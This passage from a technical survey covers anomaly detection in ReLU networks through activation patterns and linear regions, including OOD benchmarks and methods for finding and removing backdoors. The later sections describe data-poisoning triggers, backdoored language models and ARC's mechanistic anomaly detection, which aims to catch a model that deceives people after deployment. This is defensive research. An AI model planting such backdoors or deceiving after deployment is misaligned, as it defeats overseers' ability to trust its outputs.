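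This condition often fails for fully connected image networks, although Yahiaoui and colleagues consider it almost always true because the first layer usually has more units than inputs. In the earlier example with 784 inputs and 100 units, the rank is at most 100, so the box accepts some inputs arbitrarily far away.

The protection also depends on which values the box limits. At (−10, −10), all three pre-activations are outside their limits, but the ReLU outputs are all 0, as they are throughout region 000. A box on the ReLU outputs, which is what Henzinger and colleagues use, therefore accepts this input.

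A box on a later layer can miss distant inputs even if it limits pre-activations. The extra second-layer unit from the first section has the pre-activation h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 on the unit square. At (21.5, −10), the hidden values are 21.5, 0 and 10.5, so this pre-activation is 0, the middle of that range.

### From a warning to a score

Yahiaoui and colleagues turn the monitor into a detector with a graded score, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS). In fully connected networks, BBAS clusters the training inputs of each class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns instead of by their hidden values. It repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their farthest-apart members. The patterns within a cluster then differ in few bits, so the box around the cluster tends to span fewer regions and include less empty space.

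For convolutional networks, BBAS records each channel's activation fraction, the share of positions with a positive pre-activation. A channel is the grid of values that a convolutional layer produces by applying one filter at every position in an image. If 16 of 64 positions are positive, the fraction is 25%, wherever those positions are. BBAS uses this fraction because moving an object by a few pixels changes which positions are positive, although the content of the image is the same.

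For these networks, BBAS clusters images by the sum of absolute differences between their activation fractions. The number of clusters in each class is the square root of its number of training images, rounded down, which gives 70 clusters for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images. Each box limits the activation fraction, minimum and maximum of every monitored channel, and the values in the last hidden layer.

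BBAS scores an input against a box in two ways. The exceedance count is the number of limits the input breaks, and the exceedance distance is the sum of the amounts by which it breaks them. The scores for the unit-square box are as follows.

| Input | Pre-activations | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
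| (8, 6) | 8, 6, 13 | 3 | 24 |
| (80, 60) | 80, 60, 139 | 3 | 276 |

The count can't exceed the number of monitored values, while the distance keeps growing.

An input's score for a class is its lowest score against any of that class's boxes. The basic version uses only the class the network predicts, which is risky when no class has a high probability. A weighted version averages the scores of all classes, using the network's probabilities as weights. For example, if an image scores 10 as a cat and 30 as a dog, and the network gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the weighted score is 18.

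For convolutional networks, BBAS normalizes several of the measurements before setting limits. It treats each layer's channel minimums as a vector and divides that vector by its length, and it does the same for the maximums and for the last hidden layer. Dividing by a length is not an affine operation, so the accepted pieces within a region can have curved borders instead of being polyhedra.

Normalization also removes most of the information about magnitude. If a detector normalized the three pre-activations in the example, the third would be at most 0.58 on the unit square, but 0.79 at (8, 6) and 0.81 at (80, 60). Both inputs would still break the limit, but by almost the same amount, 0.22 and 0.23, and they would break no other limit. Activation fractions don't change within a region either. The image version of BBAS is therefore much less sensitive to distance than a box on raw pre-activations,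 although this matters less for images because pixel values have a fixed range.

### Results on OpenOOD

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on the public benchmark *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In the revised version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the normal data. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places.

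The tables compare BBAS with the network's confidence and three other methods. KNN measures the distance from an input's last hidden values to those of the nearest training examples. ViM combines the logits with the part of the hidden values that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. SCALE rescales the hidden values before computing a score from the logits. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a smaller version with 200.

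AUROC on far-OOD images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.73% | 77.76% | 90.13% | 85.23% |
| KNN | 92.96% | 82.40% | 93.16% | 90.18% |
| ViM | 93.48% | 81.70% | 91.26% | 92.68% |
| SCALE | 86.39% | 81.42% | 93.98% | 96.53% |
| BBAS, count, predicted class | 94.47% | 88.03% | 91.52% | 91.83% |
| BBAS, count, weighted | 94.50% | 88.65% | 94.83% | 95.11% |
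| BBAS, distance, weighted | 95.08% | 87.55% | 95.07% | 95.13% |

AUROC on near-OOD images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 76.02% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 80.18% | 81.57% | 71.10% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 74.98% | 78.68% | 72.08% |
| SCALE | 84.84% | 80.99% | 84.84% | 81.36% |
| BBAS, count, predicted class | 90.67% | 77.45% | 79.91% | 75.54% |
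| BBAS, count, weighted | 90.74% | 79.96% | 83.58% | 78.60% |
| BBAS, distance, weighted | 90.76% | 80.26% | 84.09% | 77.90% |

On far-OOD images, weighted BBAS performs best on the first three datasets, with its largest margin on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, SCALE does better, with an FPR95 of 16.5% compared with 22.4% for weighted BBAS. ASH, a related method, also scores slightly higher than BBAS there, with an AUROC of 95.74%.

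BBAS has no clear advantage on near-OOD images. It matches KNN on CIFAR-10 but scores lower than SCALE on the other three datasets, by almost three points on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, its best result is the same as that of confidence alone.

Much of its near-OOD performance appears to come from the network's probabilities rather than the boxes. The version that uses only the predicted class does worse than confidence alone on three of the four datasets. Weighting by class probability adds 2.5 to 3.7 points to the count on those three.

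The comparison with SCALE on CIFAR-10 is less reliable. Yahiaoui and colleagues took the results for other methods from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard. They list SCALE's scores on three of the four far-OOD sets as 98.7%, 95.0% and 91.7%. An average of 86.4% would require a score of about 60% on the fourth set, MNIST, so the individual scores and the average may come from different networks.

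BBAS is easy to set up. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use the benchmark's validation images to tune it. Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network on the training data. Scoring the whole test set added 0.8 seconds to the time needed to run the network.

### What on/off information contributes

The results above don't show whether BBAS benefits from activation patterns or just from having more measurements, so Yahiaoui and colleagues built boxes from one kind of measurement at a time. The table gives the AUROC for the exceedance count, using only the predicted class.

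| Values in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| Channel minimums | 94.27% | 90.54% | 86.44% | 77.92% |
| Channel maximums | 93.29% | 89.72% | 87.50% | 75.83% |
| Activation fractions | 95.83% | 90.15% | 87.18% | 72.06% |
| All combined | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

Activation fractions alone give the best result on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, 3.3 points above the last hidden layer's result, but the worst on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where they fall 7.6 points below that layer's result.

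Part of this contrast comes from the choice of layers, since the fractions measure how often channels are on in the convolutional layers, not in the last hidden layer. The minimums and maximums come from the same convolutional layers, so comparing the fractions with them is fairer. On far-OOD images, the fractions beat the better of the minimums and maximums by 1.6 points for CIFAR-10 and trail it by 0.3 points for CIFAR-100. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, they trail by 5.9 points.

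Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the weak near-OOD results to low-level features such as edges and colors, which differ between photographs and handwritten digits but not much between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Earlier layers respond mainly to such features. For CIFAR-100, monitoring three convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%.

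Using on/off information to form the clusters makes little difference. Yahiaoui and colleagues compared clustering by activation fractions, channel minimums, channel maximums and last hidden values, while keeping all the measurements in the boxes. Activation fractions were best in three of the four tests, but never by more than 0.2 points. In the fourth, near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, they were the worst, 1.4 points behind the last hidden values.

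The main gain over ordinary feature distances is on far-OOD images, and it comes from adding measurements of convolutional layers. Using boxes instead of distances makes little difference, since a box detector that limits only the last hidden layer scores within 1.1 points of KNN, which uses the same layer, in all four tests. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not test all the other measurements together without activation fractions, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on those fractions.

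In the tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, BBAS uses the outputs of the last encoder block of ViT-B/16 and Swin-T both to form clusters and to set limits. These outputs are continuous values, so the tests use no on/off information from ReLU patterns. The table shows the AUROC on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | ViT, far | Swin, far | ViT, near | Swin, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
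| KNN | 90.81% | 89.37% | 74.11% | 71.62% |
| ViM | 92.84% | 93.20% | 77.03% | 75.24% |
| BBAS, count, weighted | 92.02% | 92.98% | 82.33% | 83.02% |
| BBAS, distance, weighted | 92.14% | 93.03% | 81.20% | 82.33% |

ViM is slightly better than BBAS on far-OOD images, but BBAS is clearly better on near-OOD images. BBAS's best near-OOD scores are also higher than those of the strongest other methods tested, which reached 80.09% for ViT and 78.97% for Swin. SCALE had no published results for these networks. BBAS's largest near-OOD advantage on any network comes from clusters and boxes without activation patterns, so it doesn't support the idea that linear regions reveal near-OOD images.

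### Densities instead of limits

A box treats every value between its limits as equally normal. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, instead measure how common each value was in training. They criticize on/off patterns for discarding this information.

Their method first multiplies each hidden value by a gradient that shows how strongly the unit pushes the network's prediction away from equal probabilities for all classes. It then maps the product to a number between 0 and 1 and looks up its density in a histogram of the training data. The unit's coverage is

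min(density, r) / r,

where r is the density at which a value counts as fully familiar. The detector averages the coverage over the units in each layer, adds up the layers and flags inputs with a low total. If a unit's training values cluster around 0.1 and 0.9, a new value of 0.5 has almost no coverage, while a single box would accept it.

Coverage and BBAS with the weighted count perform similarly on the same far-OOD sets and network architectures. Their respective AUROCs are 94.60% and 94.50% for CIFAR-10, 86.98% and 88.65% for CIFAR-100, and 95.29% and 95.11% for ImageNet-1K.

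The gradient contributes much of the performance. In a test on one block of layers in an ImageNet network, using the hidden values without it raised FPR95 from 16.6% to 35.7%. The gradient depends partly on the network's confidence, so this method, like weighted BBAS, combines hidden values with information from the output. Liu, Tian and colleagues did not test an on/off version, so their experiments don't show how much reducing each value to one bit worsens detection.

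Coverage also needs more careful tuning. One setting controls how steeply the method maps the products to a range from 0 to 1, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10 increased FPR95 from 23.5% to 92.7%. Liu, Tian and colleagues chose such settings with OpenOOD's validation data, which BBAS did not use.

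## Distance to region boundaries and the local density of regions

Detectors that use stored patterns, boxes or histograms compare an input with a record of the training data. The distance from an input to the nearest region boundary can be computed from the network alone, without such a record. So can the local density of regions, which measures how many boundaries lie close to the input. If either quantity differed between normal and anomalous inputs, a detector could use it and store little more than a threshold.

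### The distance formula

Within one region, each unit's pre-activation is an affine function g(x) = w · x + c, where w is its gradient with respect to the input. The unit's boundary is the hyperplane on which g is zero. Moving straight toward the hyperplane changes g by ‖w‖ per unit of length, so the distance to it is |g(x)| / ‖w‖. Hanin and Rolnick take the smallest of these values:

distance(x) = min over all units of |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖.

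The formula is exact even for units in deep layers, whose boundaries bend where they enter another region. No other unit changes state on the way to the nearest hyperplane, so the path stays inside the region, where every g is valid. A unit with a zero gradient has no boundary nearby and is left out of the formula.

At the input (0.8, 0.6) in the three-unit network, the pre-activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and their gradients have lengths 1, 1 and √2. The third unit's boundary is nearest, at a distance of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Adding the second-layer unit from the first section, which has pre-activation 0.1 and gradient (−1, −1), reduces the distance to the nearest boundary to 0.1/√2, or about 0.07.

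Adding a unit that doesn't affect the existing ones can't increase the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a randomly initialized network with N units, the average distance is at least a constant divided by N if gradients stay moderate and biases don't cluster. The inputs within a distance ε of a boundary form a layer of thickness 2ε around it. The total area of the boundaries grows in proportion to N, so these layers fill a share of the space proportional to Nε. If ε is a small enough multiple of 1/N, most inputs are farther than ε from every boundary.

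In experiments on MNIST, the average distance to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. Individual distances in one small network varied over many orders of magnitude, so a very short distance isn't unusual in itself.

The distance also depends on the units of the input. Dividing all pixel values by 255 and multiplying the first-layer weights by 255 leaves every output unchanged but makes every distance 255 times shorter. A threshold therefore applies only to one network with one input scale. Finding the exact distance takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient for every unit, which for ResNet-50 means millions of gradients per image.

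### Estimating local density

The simplest estimate of density counts how often the activation pattern changes along a path. Hanin and Rolnick compute this count exactly for straight lines by splitting the line layer by layer. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) counts changes along a path through three data points and along another that is very unlikely to pass near real data. Sampling points along a path takes one forward pass per point, but it misses any region that lies entirely between two samples. The count also misses boundaries that run alongside the path without crossing it.

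*Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) instead bounds the number of regions in a ball around the input. The method calculates, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation could move if the input moved by at most r. If C units could change sign, the ball contains at most 2^C regions. At (0.8, 0.6) with r = 0.3, the three pre-activations can move by up to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.42. Only the third could reach zero, so C = 1 and the bound is two regions, which is the actual number. With r = 0.2, C = 0 and the ball lies in one region.

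The computation for s layers of m units grows as m²s. The bound becomes loose for larger balls because the possible movements add up from layer to layer. Zhu and colleagues kept the radius r small, and they shrank their MNIST images to 6 by 6 pixels to limit the computation.

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) gives an estimate that takes less computation. The method picks 25 random directions, all perpendicular to each other, and takes the two points at distance r from the input along each one, for 50 points in total. It then counts the units whose pre-activation is positive at some of these points and negative at others. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this took about 28 seconds per 1,000 images on one graphics card.

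Increasing r makes the neighborhood cross more boundaries, but the counts differ less from place to place, and deep layers distort the neighborhood's shape more. For a CIFAR-10 network, the distortion stayed low up to about r = 0.014. The boundary count also depends on the neighborhood's distance from the origin. In a randomly initialized network, it fell steadily as the neighborhood moved from the origin toward the point with every coordinate equal to 10.

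SplineCam computes every region on a two-dimensional slice, but a slice around one image took about seven minutes for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. The time grows roughly in proportion to the slice's area. For the VGG networks, Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers, so those results are exact only for the modified networks.

The average region area depends on the size of the slice. Around some training images, it first rose and then fell as the slice grew. To test the effect of orientation, Humayun and colleagues cut 20 randomly oriented slices through each of five training images. The average region area varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than individual region areas did within a slice, so they suggest that one slice may be enough. But averages vary less than the values that go into them. For a detector, the variation between slices has to be small compared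 with the difference between normal and anomalous images, and this test didn't measure that difference.

The network's design and training also affect the density of regions. On the same slice of input space for MNIST, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with fewer parameters had 8,814. Training VGG11 on randomly altered copies of its training images made the regions around test images much denser.

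### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose regions, which they call polytopes, as a unit for explaining what a network has learned. A common alternative treats each feature as a direction in a hidden layer and the vector's length as the feature's strength, so scaling a vector shouldn't change its meaning. But scaling the hidden values far enough does change the class that a network predicts. Black and colleagues expected boundaries to mark where meanings change, and so to be denser between classes than within them.

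They tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For two images, they took the hidden values at one layer and the on/off patterns of all units from that layer to the output. They divided the Hamming distance between the patterns by the straight-line distance between the hidden values, because images of different classes also tend to lie farther apart. The result is a density in the space of hidden values, not of images. It can undercount boundaries, because a unit that switches on and off again between the two points doesn't add to the Hamming distance.

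Black and colleagues found that boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew toward the output of the trained network and was absent in the untrained network they used as a control. They describe it as small but significant, with a t statistic of 14.7 on about 1,873 degrees of freedom. If the densities in both groups are roughly normal with equal spread, those figures imply that boundaries are denser between a random pair from different classes than between a random pair from one class only about 60% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

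They also moved gradually from one image's hidden values to another's and estimated the density at each step. From an early layer, density was highest midway, where the predicted class changed most often, though they call this trend relatively weak. From later layers, density fell along the path and the curve flattened.

Black and colleagues also scaled a single image's hidden values up and down. If dense boundaries marked the limits of a feature's normal range, the predicted class should have changed where boundaries were dense. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original values and the origin. But as the values grew beyond their normal size, boundaries became sparser while the predicted class kept changing. The same peak appeared when they started from random noise instead of an image, but not when they used an untrained network. The peak therefore comes from training, but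 it doesn't distinguish an image from noise.

Black and colleagues grouped words and word fragments by their hidden values in GPT-2 Small, and separately by on/off patterns alone. Both methods produced groups with a recognizable common meaning, such as decimal points or spans of time, which shows that the patterns keep much of the information in the hidden values. However, the experiments on language models did not measure boundary density or show that boundaries separate meanings. When the team looked for meaningful directions in the same model, most of those they found also had a single meaning.

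### Objections and replies

Critics of the polytope view argued that normalization should make training favor meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. A transformer rescales each vector to a roughly fixed length whenever a layer reads it, which preserves the direction but may move the vector into another polytope. The scaling factor depends on everything the vector represents, so the network can't easily control it. The authors found this objection reasonable but replied that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, for example, each polytope is a cone and contains whole directions. They added that the layers remain nonlinear after normalization, and that they had not thought about the question in depth.

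The paper also argued that polytopes matter only for what a purely linear model can't explain. Critics answered that the direction view doesn't assume a linear network, because nonlinear steps can turn meaningful directions in one layer into new ones in the next. Every ReLU network, even a random one, divides its input space into polytopes, so their existence alone doesn't make them useful for explanation.

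Black and colleagues acknowledged that there is no method yet for breaking a polytope into parts. With directions, one can in principle add "sunny day" to a picture of a duck. They suggested looking for directions among the on/off patterns, but expected these directions to interfere with one another. In the paper itself, they say they are "not sure" that the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

For anomaly detection, the measurements matter more than the debate. A detector can work without an explanation of the network, as long as the local density of regions differs reliably between normal and anomalous inputs.

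### Density around training data and elsewhere

Hanin and Rolnick measured boundary distances at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as MNIST images. The results were similar for training and test images, so the average distance barely distinguished digits from noise.

SplineCam did show larger regions around random points than around training or test images. Humayun and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 and took slices of the input space around 25 training images, 25 test images and five random points. After 100 passes through the data, the difference appeared at all three widths. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points.

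Both results are evidence against the idea that dense boundaries signal an anomaly, but the evidence is limited. Five random points are a small sample, and random pixels are much easier to detect as anomalies than photographs from another dataset, which neither paper tested.

SplineCam also found that in fully connected MNIST networks with layers of 32 units or more, a few training images had unusually small regions around them, while test images did not. Humayun and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorized these images. A detector that learned its normal range only from training images could therefore set the wrong limit for new normal inputs.

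### How training moves the boundaries

Density near the data also changes during training. Humayun and colleagues (2024) describe three phases. Density usually falls after initialization, then rises while the network learns to fit the training examples. Much later it falls again, as boundaries move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this last phase region migration.

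They confirmed the migration with SplineCam on an MNIST network late in training. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of equal area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The migration coincided with grokking, in which a network begins to perform well on new inputs long after it has fitted the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists shifts in linear regions as one of several proposed explanations for grokking.

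Not every network goes through all three phases. Batch normalization pulls boundaries toward the training data, and in a ResNet-18 trained with it on ImageNet, density around test images kept rising. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) finds that stronger weight decay, which keeps weights smaller during training, typically gives lower density, and it derives an upper bound on density late in training that depends on the strength of the decay.

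The same image can therefore lie among dense boundaries at one point in training and sparse ones later, even though it is equally normal at both. At a minimum, a detector would need its threshold recalibrated after any further training.

### Boundary density as an anomaly score

The three-unit network shows why neither a short nor a long distance reliably indicates an anomaly. Suppose again that all training inputs lie in the triangle. The normal input (0.50, 0.49) is 0.007 from the nearest boundary and the anomalous input (8, 6) is 6 away, so a rule that flags short distances gets both wrong. A rule that flags long distances can catch (8, 6), but it can't distinguish the normal input (0.3, 0.4) from the anomalous input (0.7, 0.6), because both are 0.21 from the nearest boundary.

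If region migration concentrates boundaries where the predicted class changes, a high density of regions may also indicate that the network is likely to be wrong, even on a familiar kind of input. But the network's confidence is already low near the decision boundary, so density would be useful only if it revealed errors that confidence misses. Zhu and colleagues propose searching for the places with the most regions, which might lie near backdoor triggers or adversarial images, but they did not test this.

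None of these studies reports an AUROC for boundary distance or boundary density on a standard benchmark. The closest available result is from *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), which measures how many training examples have activation patterns similar to the input's rather than how many boundaries surround the input. It weights each training example by exp(−H²/(2ρ²)), where H is the Hamming distance between the two patterns in the last ReLU layer and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls as H grows. The score is high if few training examples are close to the input or if the network misclassifies those that are.

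The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ji and colleagues chose the settings on normal images alone, without any OOD examples.

| Score | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | SVHN, VGG16 | SVHN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 82.9% | 82.7% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 85.3% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| Distance to nearest cluster of hidden values | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 89.2% |
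| Training examples with similar patterns | 85.8% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 91.5% |

The pattern score was the best of the four on SVHN and slightly behind the cluster distance on CIFAR-100. It was weaker than entropy at finding misclassified normal images. Averaged over networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the pattern score fell 0.6 points short of the best method in each test, and entropy fell 0.2 points short. The pattern score's success on OOD images depends on comparing the input with training examples, which boundary distance and boundary density do not do.

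## Finding backdoors through the affine map of each region

A model with a backdoor may assign the label "speed limit" to both an image of a speed limit sign and an image of a stop sign with the trigger, but only the second gets that label because of the trigger. If the two images lie in different regions, the slopes of their affine maps may show which features produced each decision.

In the first section, the three-unit network returned 0.7 for three inputs. A feature's contribution to the output is its slope in the region's affine map multiplied by its value. The contributions and the map's constant add up to the output.

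| Input | Pattern | Slopes | Contributions | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 110 | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 111 | −1, −1 | −0.7, −0.6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| (0.7, −2) | 100 | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The feature x2 raises the output for (0.3, 0.4), lowers it for (0.7, 0.6) and has no effect for (0.7, −2).

### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

This idea is a special case of mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault. The model may predict that they will show a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have left a convincing fake. A detector that is given many cases in which the diamond stayed should tell whether the model makes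 a new prediction for the usual reason.

This differs from OOD detection because an input can look ordinary and still trigger an unusual mechanism, or look strange and trigger the usual one. ARC hopes a successful method would also catch a model that answers honestly in training but deliberately misleads people after deployment.

ARC suggests backdoors as a test problem because the researchers know which mechanism produced each output. It expects recognizing a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without ever seeing the trigger.

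Tests on language models have had mixed results. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and their detector flagged the untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 94%. However, a detector could solve this task just by spotting the name, as EleutherAI, their research group, acknowledged in its *MAD research update*. When the names varied and the test included new ones, the best detector averaged 87% if it learned from normal examples alone and 94% if it could also use the unlabeled test inputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added a second model and found no detector that worked for all models and tasks.

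Most of these detectors look for unusual hidden values, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the new input relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together.

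On a benchmark of backdoored image models, their method scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. The score combines the drop in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy, and a defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. In one language model, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Four detectors based on hidden values had AUROCs between 45% and 76% on this backdoor, while the new method reached 98%. The new method needs more computation than those detectors, and it needs a set of inputs that the model is known to process normally.

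None of these tests used activation patterns or affine maps. They support the idea that a network handles triggered inputs with a different mechanism, but they don't show that linear regions are a good way to detect it.

### Clustering hidden values

An early method based on the same idea looks for the backdoor in the training data. Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning this data, which means adding examples that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label, such as stop signs with a sticker that are labeled as speed limit signs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network recognizes ordinary speed limit signs by their own features but the poisoned examples by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker, so the hidden values should differ between the two groups.

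Activation clustering works as follows:

- Train the network on the suspect data, then run the same data through it and record the values in the last hidden layer.
- Separate the examples by class and reduce each example's values to ten numbers.
- Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
- Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples.

Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, using a small pattern of inverted pixels in one corner as the trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's hidden values separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also reached 100% accuracy on traffic signs and on film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end.

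When a class contains several kinds of image, k-means might split it by kind instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They suggest this is because the network had to learn to tell 7s and 8s from 4s, but not from each other.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the last step, deciding whether one of them is poisoned, is essential. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide. The simplest uses cluster size. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the smaller cluster held about 15% of the images, whereas in clean classes it held at least 30%. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly. The most reliable way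 was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. The new network mostly gave clean images their original label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

This also gives the correct labels for repairing the network. After relabeling the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues trained the backdoored network for another 14 passes over the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Error rates on a test set that included triggered images fell from about 33% to at most 1.6% per class.

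Activation clustering has done less well in tests by other researchers. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022) compared it with a method that clusters heatmaps instead of hidden values. A heatmap shows each pixel's share of the class score, computed by passing the score backward through the layers. The attack put a 3-by-3-pixel sticker on 50 km/h speed limit signs and labeled them as 80 km/h. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method found and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

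| Poisoned share of the class | Hidden values: found | Hidden values: wrongly flagged | Heatmaps: found | Heatmaps: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% |

The backdoor worked every time at all five levels, including 2%, where both methods split the clean images roughly in half and found nothing. Heatmaps were clearly better at 5%, which suggests that the role each feature plays in a decision can reveal more than the hidden values do. But the heatmaps took much longer to compare, and Schulth and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew which class to suspect.

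### Clustering the contributions

In a ReLU network, the affine map makes it simple to divide an output among the features. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, by Eirik Høyheim and colleagues, uses this division to find and then remove a backdoor. The method assumes that the attacker poisoned the training data and that the trigger sets certain features to fixed values.

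For each input, the method uses the slopes of the affine map to compute every feature's contribution to the output before the final activation function. Triggered inputs should form a group because the trigger features contribute about the same amount to the output for each of them, while the other features' contributions vary.

To find such groups, Høyheim and colleagues reduce the contributions to fewer dimensions with a method that compares their proportions rather than their size. They then apply HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring their number in advance, unlike k-means. They treat the largest cluster as normal. For every other cluster, they compute each feature's average contribution, subtract the average in the normal cluster and square the difference. An analyst then checks the features with the largest differences for suspicious values, such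 as a single value that occurs throughout the cluster.

A hypothetical unit shows how a backdoor could appear in a region's affine map. Internet packets carry a time-to-live (TTL), a number that limits how many routers may pass them on. Suppose that normal traffic has a TTL of at most 64, the trigger is a TTL of 66, and the network has learned the unit ReLU(TTL − 64), which adds ten times its output to the "benign" score. For normal traffic the unit is off, so the TTL has a slope of 0 through this unit and adds nothing to the score. For triggered traffic the unit is on, the slope is 10 and the score rises by 20. The trigger moves the input to another region, where the affine map depends heavily on a feature that normally has no influence.

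The size of a contribution depends on which value of the feature counts as zero. In this example, the TTL contributes 10 × 66 = 660, and the constant of the affine map falls by 640. If we measured the TTL from 64, it would contribute 10 × 2 = 20. If we measured it from 66, the trigger value would be 0 and contribute nothing, although the backdoor would work exactly as before. A trigger made of black pixels with value 0 also contributes nothing. Clustering the slopes themselves would avoid this problem, but Høyheim and colleagues did not test that.

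### Removing the paths that the trigger uses

An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature to the output through units that are on. Each active path contributes the product of its weights, and the feature's slope is the sum of these products. In region 111 of the three-unit network, x1 has one active path through the first unit, with product 1 × 1 = 1, and one through the third, with product 1 × (−2) = −2, so its slope is −1. In region 110, the third unit is off, so only the first path remains and the slope is 1.

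This suggests a way to remove a backdoor without retraining. After the analyst identifies the trigger features, the method finds the paths that are commonly active for inputs in the suspicious cluster. It then zeroes the weights that connect the trigger features to the first hidden layer along those paths. In the TTL example, this turns the unit into ReLU(−64), which is always off. The backdoor disappears and the score for normal traffic stays the same. In a real network, the outputs for clean inputs may depend on some of the same weights, so the repair can reduce accuracy.

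Høyheim and colleagues count a path as common only if more than 50 inputs in a cluster use it. Their algorithm records all the active weights for an input together, so in effect it looks for activation patterns that more than 50 inputs share. Such patterns exist in a small network with tabular data. In the larger networks that He and colleagues studied, nearly every training example had its own pattern, so this threshold would leave almost nothing to remove.

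### Tests on intrusion detection

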